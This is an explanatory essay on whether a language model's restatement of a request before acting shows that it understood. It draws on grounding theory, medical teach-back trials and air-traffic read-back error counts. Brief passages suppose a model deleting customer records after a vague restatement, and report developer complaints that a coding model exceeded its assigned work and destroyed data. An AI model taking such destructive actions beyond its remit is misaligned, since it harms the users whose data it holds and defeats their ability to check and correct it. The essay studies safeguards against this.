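# Restating a request before acting: does it show whether a language model understood what was wanted?

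## What a restatement is meant to catch

A restatement is a language model's account, before it acts, of what it takes a request to mean. It lets the person who made the request correct a misunderstanding while a sentence is still enough to fix it. Medicine and aviation have older versions of this check. In teach-back, a clinician asks a patient to explain instructions in their own words, then corrects any mistakes and asks again. In read-back, a pilot repeats a clearance to the air traffic controller, who confirms or corrects it. Restating matters more now that language models edit files, send messages and change databases for users, because a misunderstood instruction can do damage before anyone reads a reply.

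Suppose an office manager asks a model with write access to the company's database to "clean up the customer table". The manager wants the phone numbers put in one format and the stray spaces removed, but every customer kept, because the accountants need the old accounts for an audit. The model interprets the request as removing customers who have stopped buying. If it writes, "I will delete the 4,100 customers who have placed no order in two years," the manager sees the error at once. If it writes, "I will tidy the customer table so that the data is accurate and up to date," the manager agrees, and the model deletes the same 4,100 customers. The vaguer sentence isn't false, but it describes what the manager wants and what the model plans to do equally well, so the manager can't tell from it which one will happen.

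Misunderstood tasks are a real concern. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the hypothetical example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

### Intent, misreading and underspecified requests

Intent here means what the person wants done, including limits and purposes they did not write down. The audit is part of the manager's intent even though the manager did not mention it in the request. A misreading is a difference between the person's intent and the task as the model understood it.

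An underspecified request leaves open something that matters to the person and that the model must fill in. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) similarly define an underspecified prompt as one that omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. One of their examples is a travel assistant whose instructions never mention visas. Some of its answers will warn the traveller about entry requirements and some will not, and both kinds comply with the instructions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a narrower, more mathematical definition, which they distinguish from ambiguity. They call a problem underspecified when the known facts leave more than one possible answer. For example, an animal known only to swim may be a penguin or a dolphin. The broader definition suits the manager's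 case better, because a restatement ought to bring out both the ambiguity of "clean up" and the missing requirement to keep every row.

A model given an underspecified request may still fill the gap as the person would have. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 reliably met an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases. The figure fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Those models are old now, but the pattern makes sense because a model can guess common wishes more easily than particular ones like the audit.

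A small ambiguity can also cause a misreading. In one case from *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of what users were thinking as they talked to models, GPT-5.4 had to infer why a user had sent a message. The model took "it" to mean the switches it had just been explaining, but the user was still worried about licensing.

### Why new words are better evidence than "yes"

The idea that a listener should give evidence of understanding comes from the study of conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding, a process in which speaker and listener work together until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood.

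Clark and Brennan describe four states a listener may be in: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing but not catching the words, hearing the words correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. A listener who misreads a request has reached the third state but not the fourth. In their example, taken from the Marx Brothers, Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico heard every word and could have repeated the sentence perfectly without revealing his mistake.

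*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) ranks five kinds of evidence that a listener has understood, roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, starting a relevant next turn, acknowledgement, demonstration (which includes paraphrase) and verbatim display. A listener who says "uh huh" merely asserts that they understand, while a paraphrase shows what they understood and a verbatim repetition shows what they heard. People mostly use verbatim repetition for things like telephone numbers and addresses, where the whole difficulty is hearing correctly. A model already has the request as text, so repeating it proves next to nothing, and the higher rank of verbatim display is no argument against asking models to use their own words.

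"Yes" is weak evidence of understanding because people say it both when they understand and when they don't. *Tool: Teach-Back*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), warns that patients asked "Do you understand?" often indicate that they do when they may not. Some wrongly believe they have understood, and others are embarrassed to admit confusion. A paraphrase is better evidence if it commits the speaker to a particular interpretation, because different misunderstandings tend to produce different paraphrases. The sentence about tidying the table is little better than a "yes" because it doesn't commit the speaker to one.

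In ordinary talk people seldom need a separate restatement, because the reply shows how the listener understood them. Clark and Schaefer give a recorded example in which one speaker asks who evaluates a property and the other answers that the building society's surveyor does. The first speaker, who had meant to ask who decides the asking price, says so and asks again. Students correct ChatGPT in the same way. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects messages that begin "no i meant", and one in which a student tells the model to keep the whole essay and only cut about 300 words. These corrections come after the model has done the work, but little is lost because the work was only text. When the model's next turn is a deletion, the user sees the misreading only once the damage is done, whereas a restatement would show it before the model acts.

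People make far fewer errors when they can correct each other during the exchange. *Steering While It Speaks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredith Krych (2004) in which one person talked another through building a model out of blocks. Pairs working from a recording made about eight times as many errors as pairs who could talk but could not see the workspace. The experiment compared conversation with no conversation, so it doesn't show how many errors a single restatement would prevent.

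*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports that Shaikh and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models, without prompting, produced fewer grounding acts than people and tended to assume common ground rather than build it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which models were 77.5% less likely than people to include such acts.

### The three links and the catch rate

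A restatement can prevent a wrong action only if it shows the misreading, the person notices it, and the correction changes what the model does, and any of these steps can fail by itself.

A restatement doesn't reveal a misreading if it is vague, as in the manager's case, or if the model has filled a gap in the request without detecting it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorted the responses of research agents, which are models that search for sources and write up an answer, by how they handled underspecified queries. In some responses, the agent asked the user. In others, it stated an assumption and went on, or went on with no sign of having detected the problem. The last of these was the most common for every agent. A model that hasn't detected the gap seems unlikely to list its assumption in a restatement unless something forces it to be specific.

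The user has to notice any error in the restatement, and grounding theory gives some reason to expect that users will miss some. A restatement is evidence of understanding that the user must then accept. Clark and Schaefer propose that people accept each piece of evidence with a weaker piece, since otherwise the exchange would never end. Restating a request therefore replaces reliance on the model's "yes" with reliance on the user's. In aviation, a sender's failure to notice or correct an error in a read-back is called a hear-back error.

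*Is That Clear?* (2026) raises a related concern about clarifying questions, which ask the user to settle a specific open point, whereas a restatement proposes a reading. Users who answer these questions may feel understood and so be less inclined to check what follows. The same could be true of users who approve a restatement. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) designed an experiment in which simulated voice assistants gave people either a good or a garbled paraphrase of their medical question. They assumed that anyone who noticed a misunderstanding would be less likely to act on the advice.

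The last step fails when the model acknowledges the correction but carries on as before, or applies it to only part of the job.

The catch rate is the share of misreadings that the check leads someone to correct before the model acts. It is the product of three conditional probabilities:

catch rate = P(restatement shows it | misreading) × P(person notices and objects | shown) × P(model changes course | objection)

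Suppose, for illustration, that restatements reveal 80% of misreadings, people notice half of those, and the model acts properly on 90% of the corrections. The check then corrects 36 of every 100 misreadings (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36). Revealing every misreading would raise that to 45, while getting people to notice every revealed misreading would raise it to 72. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving the wording of restatements does little if nobody reads them.

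Each probability is conditional on the step before, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. Improving one probability can also change the others. For example, a longer restatement might show 95% of misreadings, but tired readers might catch only 35% of what it shows, and the overall catch rate would drop to about 0.30.

The same invented numbers can be used to estimate how strongly an approved restatement indicates that the model understood. If the model misreads 10 requests in 100 and people never object to a correct reading, they will object to 4 of the misreadings (0.8 × 0.5 of the 10) and approve the other 96 restatements. Six of those 96 will hide a misreading or show one that the person missed. Approval therefore lowers the chance of a misreading from 10% to a little over 6%. That reduction justifies asking for approval before an irreversible deletion, but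 perhaps not interrupting someone a hundred times over routine edits.

### Faults that an accurate restatement leaves alone

Sometimes the request itself is mistaken. Suppose the manager really does want the inactive customers deleted, believing that privacy law requires it, when tax law requires the company to keep their records. The model restates the request accurately, the manager approves it, and the model deletes the records. There was no misreading for the restatement to catch, though seeing the figure of 4,100 might, by luck, prompt the manager to check the law.

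A mistaken request calls for an objection, which a restatement does not provide. OpenAI's specification partly allows for this by treating an instruction as not applicable when the model suspects it is mistaken. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* argues that models should not silently accept false presuppositions in political questions. A restatement that faithfully repeats the manager's mistaken belief about the law would silently accept it. A mistaken request is not always clearly distinct from a misread one, because intent includes purposes. If the manager's main purpose was to obey the law, one could say that the model missed that purpose.

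In other cases the model understands the request but does something else, either because it makes a mistake in carrying it out or because something other than the request is driving its behaviour. People who call a model unwilling mean the second. OpenAI also lists execution errors separately from misunderstanding the task. From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a model misunderstood a request or understood it and did something else. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reported complaints from three developers that the coding model had gone beyond its assigned work and destroyed data. One of them said the damage began after the model had finished the requested task. The complaints do not establish a cause. If the model had misread the limits of the job, a restatement might have exposed the error. If it had understood the limits and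 exceeded them anyway, its restatement would have been accurate and would not have prevented the deletions.

### Who stands where, and where the likeness is weak

Teach-back and read-back are both forms of closed-loop communication, in which the sender gives a message, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects it. AHRQ's *Tool: Check-Back* gives the example of a physician who telephones an order for amoxicillin, 875 mg every 12 hours for 7 days. The nurse reads it back and the physician says "Correct." A model that restates a request is in the position of the nurse, patient or pilot, who receives the instruction and will carry it out. The user, like the physician or controller, gave the instruction and must judge the restatement, because only the user knows what they meant.

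Clinicians and controllers, however, usually know the task at least as well as the person repeating it back, while a user may know much less about it than the model does. A model might tell an office manager, "I will merge records that share an email address." This restatement is precise, and a database specialist would immediately ask about married couples who share an email account. The office manager may not think of them, and so may miss the misreading even though the restatement reveals it. Users may also have no settled view on the point until someone raises it, whereas a controller has normally worked out the clearance before speaking.

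The other weakness is that a good paraphrase may not prove understanding. Teach-back assumes that a patient who can explain the instructions has understood them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few well-chosen questions can rule out misunderstanding in people because people misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand in the same ways as people.

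In one study, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time when tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

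The models in that study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind current ones, so the rates should not be applied to current models. The test is also indirect, because defining a rhyme scheme is easier to do from memory than restating a request nobody has made before. But the objection does not depend on the rates. A language model can fluently paraphrase almost any sentence by working from its wording, whether or not it has settled on the right reading, and few patients could do that with a treatment plan they had not understood.

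## What trials found when patients restated their instructions

Hospitals have tried teach-back on thousands of patients, and some of the results look very good. In one Dutch emergency department, about half the patients had a gap in their understanding after an ordinary discharge talk, compared with about one in eight of those whom a nurse had asked to explain their instructions. But explaining instructions aloud also gives patients practice at remembering them, besides letting the nurse hear a mistake and correct it. A language model's restatement could give the user the same chance to notice a mistake, but the practice would matter little because the request stays in the model's input as text.

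### How the exchange goes

Teach-back starts after the clinician has explained something. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, recommend opening with a "framing statement", such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly," to show that the clinician's explanation is being tested, not the patient's intelligence. The patient then explains the information back and the clinician corrects any mistakes, and they repeat this until the patient gets it right.

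*The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* gives a consent script for gallbladder surgery. The clinician asks the patient to explain the risks, benefits and alternatives in their own words, makes specific corrections, and then checks once more. In the comparison group, the clinician asked "What questions do you have?", answered them and asked for consent. Like "Do you understand?", that question relies on patients noticing what they haven't understood. Seely and colleagues cite a study of emergency patients in which most of those with a gap in understanding were unaware of it.

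Checking again after a correction is easy to skip, but it matters because a correction can fail too. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020), a review of 20 studies, describes one in which 42 hospital patients with asthma or chronic lung disease learned to use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86% used it correctly and about six patients still did not. After another round, they all did. *Definitions and use of the teach back method in healthcare* (Shersher, Haines and colleagues, 2021) found that published definitions vary and leave some steps implied, so some trials of "teach-back" may not follow the full cycle, and two trials may have tested rather different things.

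A doctor interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* recalled a mistake that teach-back might have caught. The doctor told a man taking glipizide for diabetes to add metformin twice a day. Three months later the man's blood sugar was still high because he had taken the new drug and stopped the old one. If he had explained the plan back, the doctor might have heard the error at once, but only if he mentioned the glipizide, since "I take metformin twice a day" would have fitted both the doctor's plan and the patient's misunderstanding of it.

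Teach-back allows detection, which means finding and correcting a mistake like this. It also involves rehearsal, because the patient has to recall the instructions and say them aloud, and often hears parts of them again. Rehearsal can help even a patient who understood everything the first time, since they still have to remember it at home. Most trials compare patients who had both detection and rehearsal with patients who had neither.

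### The Dutch emergency department

Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, studied 483 adults going home from a hospital in Delft with a new diagnosis. They scored 239 patients after an ordinary discharge, spent a week training the nurses, and then scored 244 more patients whose discharge also included teach-back.

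In the teach-back group, the nurse stayed after the doctor left and asked the patient to restate the diagnosis, the treatment, the follow-up appointments and the symptoms they should return for. If the patient couldn't, the nurse explained again in different words. A researcher then asked the patient about the same four topics, and asked again by telephone two to four days later. Anything short of complete comprehension counted as a deficit.

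| Patients with a deficit | At discharge, ordinary | At discharge, teach-back | After 2–4 days, ordinary | After 2–4 days, teach-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 18.8% | 2.5% | 19.1% | 8.3% |
| Treatment | 21.8% | 4.1% | 25.8% | 9.2% |
| Follow-up appointments | 13.4% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| When to return | 41.3% | 8.1% | 51.4% | 30.1% |
| At least one of these | 49.0% | 11.9% | 53.1% | 34.1% |

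The teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a discharge talk of 3 minutes 11 seconds. This made the talk about 50% longer, though still short by most standards.

The study's outcomes do not include the number of mistakes that nurses heard and corrected, so the fall from 49.0% to 11.9% does not show that they caught about three-quarters of misunderstandings. Some deficits were probably things that patients had forgotten, not misunderstood. The teach-back patients had also gone over the same four topics with the nurse just before the researcher asked about them. Even so, 29 of the 244 had a deficit, either because the nurse had accepted a wrong or incomplete answer or because the patient had forgotten a right one within minutes.

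The telephone calls suggest that rehearsal accounted for a good part of the early gain. The share of patients with a deficit hardly changed in the ordinary group but nearly tripled in the teach-back group. Excluding the 72 people the researchers could not reach, about one in twelve of the patients who were fully informed at first in the ordinary group had developed a deficit by the time of the call, compared with one in four in the teach-back group. Recently practised knowledge seems to have faded faster. The study can't rule out another explanation, that facts a patient got wrong at first are harder to retain even after a correction. Some of the benefit lasted, as a gap of 19 percentage points remained between the groups.

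The study enrolled the two groups one after the other, without random assignment, and everyone involved knew which patients were getting teach-back. More patients in the group without teach-back came at busy times of day (68% versus 44%), although busy hours made no significant difference to scores after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Mahajan and colleagues also note that doctors and patients may have paid more attention because an observer was in the room.

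The choice of measure also makes the result look larger. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average score at discharge was 3.72 in the ordinary group and 3.95 with teach-back, a difference of about 6%. Most patients already knew most of what they had been told, so a small improvement moved many of them from "nearly complete" to "complete". The detail they had been missing could still matter a great deal if it was a symptom that meant they should return for care.

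### Trials that assigned patients at random

In a 2015 trial, *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction*, Griffey, Shin and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients with limited health literacy to teach-back or a standard discharge. Patients in the teach-back group understood their medication, self-care and follow-up instructions better but were no more satisfied. In their review, Talevski and colleagues also list "comprehension" among the results that did not change. They probably mean the patients' own rating of it, because the trial's registration, Washington University's *Use of Teach Back to Improve Comprehension of Discharge Instructions*, treats self-reported and objective comprehension separately. If so, teach-back improved patients' understanding but not their own rating of it. The size of the trial is uncertain, since the review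 gives 408 patients and the registration gives 254.

The largest test in surgery is a trial of "repeat back", another name for teach-back. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*, Fink, Prochazka and colleagues (2010) enrolled 575 patients at seven US veterans' hospitals who were due for planned operations, such as hip replacement or gallbladder removal. All went through consent on the hospitals' computer system. For half, the system also required them to express the key points satisfactorily before they could sign the form.

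Patients who repeated back scored 71.4% on a questionnaire of 23 to 26 items about the operation, and the others scored 68.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than one extra correct answer, and repeating back took 2.6 more minutes of the clinician's time. The effect was largest among patients having surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, who scored 73.4% if they repeated back and 67.7% if they didn't. The patients who repeated back had all just satisfied a clinician that they understood the key points, but on average they still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so a restatement is evidence of understanding only for the points it covers.

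This result and the Dutch one look so different partly because of how they were measured. Fink's patients improved their average score by a relative 5% or so, not far from the 6% in Delft. The two scales are too different for an exact comparison, but the Dutch effect would not have seemed dramatic if the study had reported only averages.

Trials with parents and other caregivers show more clearly what teach-back adds by itself. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants. In one of these trials, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed 85 caregivers visual aids on how much fluoride toothpaste to use for a small child, and 43 of them also did teach-back. The teach-back group came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference was not statistically significant (p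 = 0.40). A trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit, and a picture may show the amount of toothpaste so clearly that there is little left to misunderstand.

A 2026 trial in Iran, by Zelhagh and colleagues, bears more directly on detection. It split 60 children with type 1 diabetes and their mothers among teach-back, multimedia lessons and routine education. Teach-back and the multimedia lessons both did far better than routine education on a measure of self-care, and did not differ significantly from each other. The multimedia lessons did not include any check of what the mothers had understood, so extra teaching alone seems to have been enough in this trial. The evidence is weak because each group had only 20 children, and blood sugar fell so much in the teach-back and multimedia groups that Şenol and colleagues doubt whether brief education could explain it.

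The review's most impressive results concern medicine doses. In a 2008 trial by Yin and colleagues, 5.4% of caregivers in the teach-back group gave a daily medicine at a dose more than 20% off, against 47.8% of those who had standard counselling. In a 2024 trial by Carroll and colleagues, 30.4% of the teach-back group made some dosing error at home, against 54.2% of the comparison group. But in both trials the teach-back group also received picture-based instructions and a demonstration of the dose, and in Yin's they received a standard measuring tool. A good measuring tool prevents errors even in people who understood the dose. Carroll's caregivers also had to show how they would measure the dose, which may reveal more than describing it would.

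### Why the reviews disagree

Talevski and colleagues judged teach-back effective in 19 of their 20 studies, or 95%. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because only nine of the studies were randomized trials and the reviewers rated seven of the 20 as weak. The outcomes include happiness, anxiety and satisfaction as well as knowledge. Their table marks two results from a telephone health service as improvements, though both fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06 for both). It does the same for a drop in readmissions from 18% to 13% in a study of 23 patients. Some interventions were whole courses. Women with breast cancer, for example, attended eight to eleven sessions of one and a half to two hours each. It would be odd to credit the gains from a course like that to patients explaining things back.

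*Teach-Back in Clinical Communication*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues, was less favourable. According to Şenol and colleagues, it covered randomized trials with adult patients and their care partners and found no consistent effect on knowledge. It did find improvements in self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence that they can manage their condition, and in some health behaviours. The certainty of the evidence was low to very low, and results varied widely between trials. Şenol's own review also found weaknesses in the evidence, with none of the 14 results it assessed at low risk of bias. Randomized evidence should count for more than a tally of positive studies, and knowledge is the outcome closest to what a restatement is for. The case that teach-back improves knowledge is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests.

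Some of the disagreement is explained by when patients were tested. Many of the studies tested them at the end of the session, when rehearsal helps most. Kandula and colleagues, for example, compared diabetes education with and without teach-back in 171 patients. The teach-back group remembered more immediately afterward but had no advantage two weeks later. But in a randomized trial of 83 people with diabetes, Negarandeh and colleagues found that the teach-back group still knew more after six weeks. Seely and colleagues describe a trial in which patients awaiting spinal surgery took a 27-item true-or-false test, saw their answers corrected and discussed them with a nurse by telephone. These patients still knew more six months after the operation. They took a test rather than restating information in their own words, as in teach-back, but each error was corrected, so corrected knowledge can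 last longer than a few days.

Hospitals often hope that teach-back will reduce readmissions, but the findings conflict. *Effectiveness of Discharge Education With the Teach-Back Method on 30-Day Readmission* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reported a 45% reduction, but Seely and colleagues warn that the trials were few and the selection bias high. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, most on heart failure, and found fairly consistent improvements in knowledge and self-care but inconsistent results on readmission. One hospital cut 30-day readmissions by 37%, but teach-back was only part of a new care plan it had introduced.

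The most informative heart failure study is White and colleagues (2013), who used teach-back with 276 patients over 13 months and tested what they remembered in hospital and again about a week after they went home. Patients who had spent longer being taught remembered significantly more, but those who answered correctly were no less likely to return to hospital. This is evidence against using teach-back to reduce readmissions, but it is weak evidence about whether teach-back finds misunderstandings. A patient may understand everything and return because their heart is failing, or may return because they have learned the warning signs and recognised one. The link between misunderstanding and harm is far more direct when a language model misreads "clean up the customer table" and deletes the wrong rows.

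### Where teach-back breaks down

Teach-back can check only what somebody has said. In Delft, doctors told 63% of patients which symptoms should bring them back. The researchers did not ask about topics the doctor had left out, so a patient who heard nothing about when to return could still count as having no deficit. The 11.9% figure therefore leaves out some of the patients who knew least. A few of the omissions were harmless, because patients with a fracture often got this advice from the nurse who applied the cast. The office manager who didn't mention the audit made the same kind of omission. Most patients can't be expected to know what a doctor should have told them, but a model may have enough knowledge of databases to detect that the request doesn't specify whether old accounts must stay, and to state what it has assumed.

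Some patients repeat instructions without understanding them. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the National Quality Forum, a US body that sets healthcare standards, advises clinicians that patients should show they understand and not just repeat what they heard. Trials that score recall cannot easily detect this kind of repetition, because a patient who repeats "twice a day with food" gets the same mark whether or not they know which drug it applies to. The risk of repetition without understanding is greater with a fluent language model.

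Patients can also feel that the clinician is talking down to them. Gorlick, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions*, found seven studies of teach-back and concluded that it improved comprehension but lowered satisfaction. Patients in one study called it "condescending". But Prochazka, Fink and colleagues (2014), in *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent*, analysed questionnaires from the veterans' trial and found that 90% of the repeat-back group were strongly satisfied with the consent process, against 87% of the others. The groups also gave similar answers about how easy the information was to understand and whether they had enough time to decide. Alternatives to surgery were the only topic on which more of the repeat-back group said they had received the right amount of information (80% against 69%). The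 framing statement is meant to keep patients from feeling examined. A user who reads a model's restatement is not being examined, and is more likely to find it tedious than insulting.

Perhaps the most common failure is that clinicians don't ask patients to restate their instructions. In a 2021 survey cited by Seely and colleagues, 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plan. Even self-reported figures like this may be too high. In a 2019 study, residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time, and training raised the actual figure to 53%. *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice*, based on observations and on interviews with 18 health professionals and four managers, suggests one reason: staff who found the exchange unnatural could become insecure about it, which affected whether they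 kept using it. Software is much better at ensuring that the step happens. The veterans' consent system required it before signing, and a developer can likewise require a model to restate every request that would delete something. This requirement doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the restatement carefully.

### What a model's restatement could share

Restating a request can expose a model's misunderstanding in much the same way it exposes a patient's. If an office manager asks a model to add a customer's new address, the model might take this to mean replacing the old one, the same mistake as in the glipizide case. If the model first says "I will replace the old address with the new one", the manager has a chance to correct it, which the doctor did not have.

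Most of the benefit patients get from rehearsing their instructions does not apply to language models. Patients must recall their instructions days after leaving the hospital, often without a written copy, whereas a model usually acts within minutes, with the request still in its input. Writing a restatement may change how well the model does the task, but that would be an effect on its reasoning, and only experiments on models can provide evidence of that.

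The size of the gains in these trials is therefore a poor guide to how many misreadings a model's restatement would catch. Counting the errors in patients' first attempts, and how many of them the clinician noticed, would be a better guide, but such counts are hard to find. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* reports that doctors corrected misunderstandings on the spot, but leaves it to future work to measure how much they corrected. A trial could also separate the effect of correction from the effect of explaining aloud by having one group of patients explain their instructions with nobody correcting them. Any advantage for full teach-back over that group would be due to the correction.

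Some of the best evidence so far that restatement can detect misunderstanding comes from the Dutch patients who had no teach-back. After their ordinary discharge talks, a researcher asked them four questions and found a deficit in understanding in 49% of them. Asking people to explain what they have understood does reveal gaps. But the researcher was looking for gaps and had a scale for scoring them, and most users will pay less attention to a model's restatement.

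## What read-back achieves in aviation, hospital teams and military orders

Aviation research has error counts that the teach-back trials lack. Researchers have used tapes of US air traffic control radio to count the wrong read-backs and how many of them controllers corrected. Pilots make few mistakes, but controllers miss a large share of them, even though checking read-backs is part of their job. Read-back also checks whether a message was received, and a person can receive an order perfectly without understanding its purpose. Military officers have run into this problem more than pilots have.

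### One clearance and its read-back

A clearance is a controller's instruction or permission to a pilot. In *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) give the example of a clearance for Air Carrier 123 to descend to 11,000 feet and stay there. The pilot should repeat the altitude along with the call sign, the name that identifies the flight on the radio. The controller compares the read-back with the altitude they meant, and ideally with their notes on the flight. If the pilot says "one zero thousand", the controller should correct it before the aircraft goes 1,000 feet too low. If the pilot says "one one thousand", the controller confirms, often just by raising no objection, so the pilot can't tell whether the controller checked the read-back or was thinking about another aircraft.

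Repeating only the number may not reveal a misunderstanding. In one incident, a controller with more than 17 aircraft on the frequency told a pilot to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot replied that he was "leaving 310 for 270". The controller assumed that both numbers were headings, but the pilot was descending from 31,000 feet to 27,000, and the aircraft came too close to another one. The read-back repeated the number correctly but, like the promise to "tidy the customer table", it fitted both what the controller wanted and what the pilot was about to do. Cardosi and colleagues therefore recommend that pilots say what kind of number they are repeating, as in "climbing to 230".

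### How many errors controllers catch

*An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) examined 49 hours of tape from ten US control towers, with 8,444 substantive messages from controllers to pilots. Fewer than 1% of the messages led to a communication error. Pilots made 19 read-back errors, and controllers failed to notice seven (37%). Because the sample contains only 19 errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths.

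The error rate is low partly because tapes don't reveal every mishearing. Pilots read back 28% of the messages in full and 37% in part. They answered nearly all the others with something like "roger" or a click of the microphone. If a pilot misheard a clearance and just said "roger", Cardosi had no error on the tape to count.

Other tape studies from the 1990s gave similar results. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) summarises Cardosi's findings as errors in at most 1% of read-backs, with 40% of those errors uncorrected. The share corrected varied widely. According to Cardosi and colleagues, controllers corrected 89% of errors in traffic flying between airports, 63% at towers, 60% in approach and departure control and only 50% on the frequencies for aircraft moving on the ground. They suspect that workload at the time matters,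 but a radio recording doesn't show what else the controller was doing.

A later study found far more errors and far fewer corrections. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006) analysed about 50 hours of approach and departure traffic at five of the busiest US facilities. About 6% of read-backs were faulty, and controllers left 665 of the 723 errors (92%) uncorrected.

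| Type of read-back error | Errors | Corrected by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 461 | 8 (1.7%) |
| Replaced something | 243 | 46 (18.9%) |
| Changed the order | 19 | 4 (21.1%) |

Much of the difference probably comes from strict scoring, which counted it as an error of omission when a pilot answered "turn left heading two one zero" with just "two one zero", though most controllers would know what the pilot meant. When Prinzo and colleagues scored more leniently, the share of faulty read-backs fell to 1.3%, close to the earlier figure. The strict count therefore does not show that controllers miss 92% of the errors that matter.

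Scoring may not explain everything. A pilot replacing one number with another is the sort of error anyone would want corrected, yet controllers corrected 38 out of 128 (30%), half the rate in the earlier approach-control tapes. Controllers in the later tapes may have had less attention to spare, because those tapes came only from the busiest periods, while the earlier ones also covered moderate traffic. Some of the replaced numbers may also have been harmless, since pilots had taken to rounding and shortening figures.

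The low correction rate for omissions matters even if most of them did no harm. A controller can notice a wrong number because it conflicts with the one they have in mind, but to notice a missing number they have to remember that it should have been there.

### Why longer messages go wrong

Prinzo and colleagues also counted the topics in each message, such as heading, altitude and speed. Pilots made an error in reading back 3.8% of messages with one topic, 6.1% with two, 8.5% with three and 25.7% with four. Some of that rise is expected, because each additional topic gives the pilot another chance to make an error. But the error rate divided by the number of topics is about 3 or 4% for messages with up to three topics and more than 6% for messages with four, so the additional chances don't seem to explain the whole rise.

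The likely cause is limited short-term memory. Prinzo and colleagues cite laboratory work in which listeners began to forget spoken words after about two seconds unless they rehearsed them, or lost them as new words came in. A pilot hearing a fourth instruction is still trying to remember the first three. Faster speech makes this worse. In a laboratory study cited by Cardosi and colleagues, a controller read the same complex clearances at two speeds. At 156 words a minute, 5% of the instructions led to a wrong read-back or a request to repeat, compared with 12% at 210 words a minute. Cardosi's group advises controllers to give no more than four instructions at a time.

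A message's length matters less when the pilot knows what is coming. Among aircraft flying between airports, 1–3% of clearances with up to four pieces of information led to a wrong read-back or a request to repeat, compared with 8% of those with five or more. These longer clearances made up 4% of the messages but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors. In the tower tapes, however, length had little effect, and pilots made no errors in reading back messages with nine or more pieces of information. Cardosi suggests that pilots often know an airport's routine and can group familiar instructions together. In Prinzo's tapes, too, length made a difference for aircraft on approach but not for those departing.

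The memory problem carries over only weakly to language models, because both the request and the restatement stay available as text.

### Three failures in the incident reports

Tapes show how often errors happen but seldom show why, so Cardosi and colleagues studied reports that pilots and controllers had submitted voluntarily to a US safety programme between 1991 and 1996. They found 407 communication errors in 386 reports.

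In 47% of the errors, the pilot read the clearance back wrongly and the controller did not correct it, which is the usual form of hear-back error. Sometimes a controller notices one mistake and misses another in the same reply. One controller told a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn when leaving 3,000. The pilot read back 13,000 and 2,000, and the controller's team caught the second error but not the first. Finding one mistake may make a listener feel that the checking is done.

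Another 25% of the errors involved no read-back. In one case, a first officer asked to fly directly to a navigation point and the controller answered that he was unable to allow it. The captain heard "when able", which means nearly the opposite. The first officer acknowledged with only the flight number, so the controller could not tell from the reply that the crew had misunderstood.

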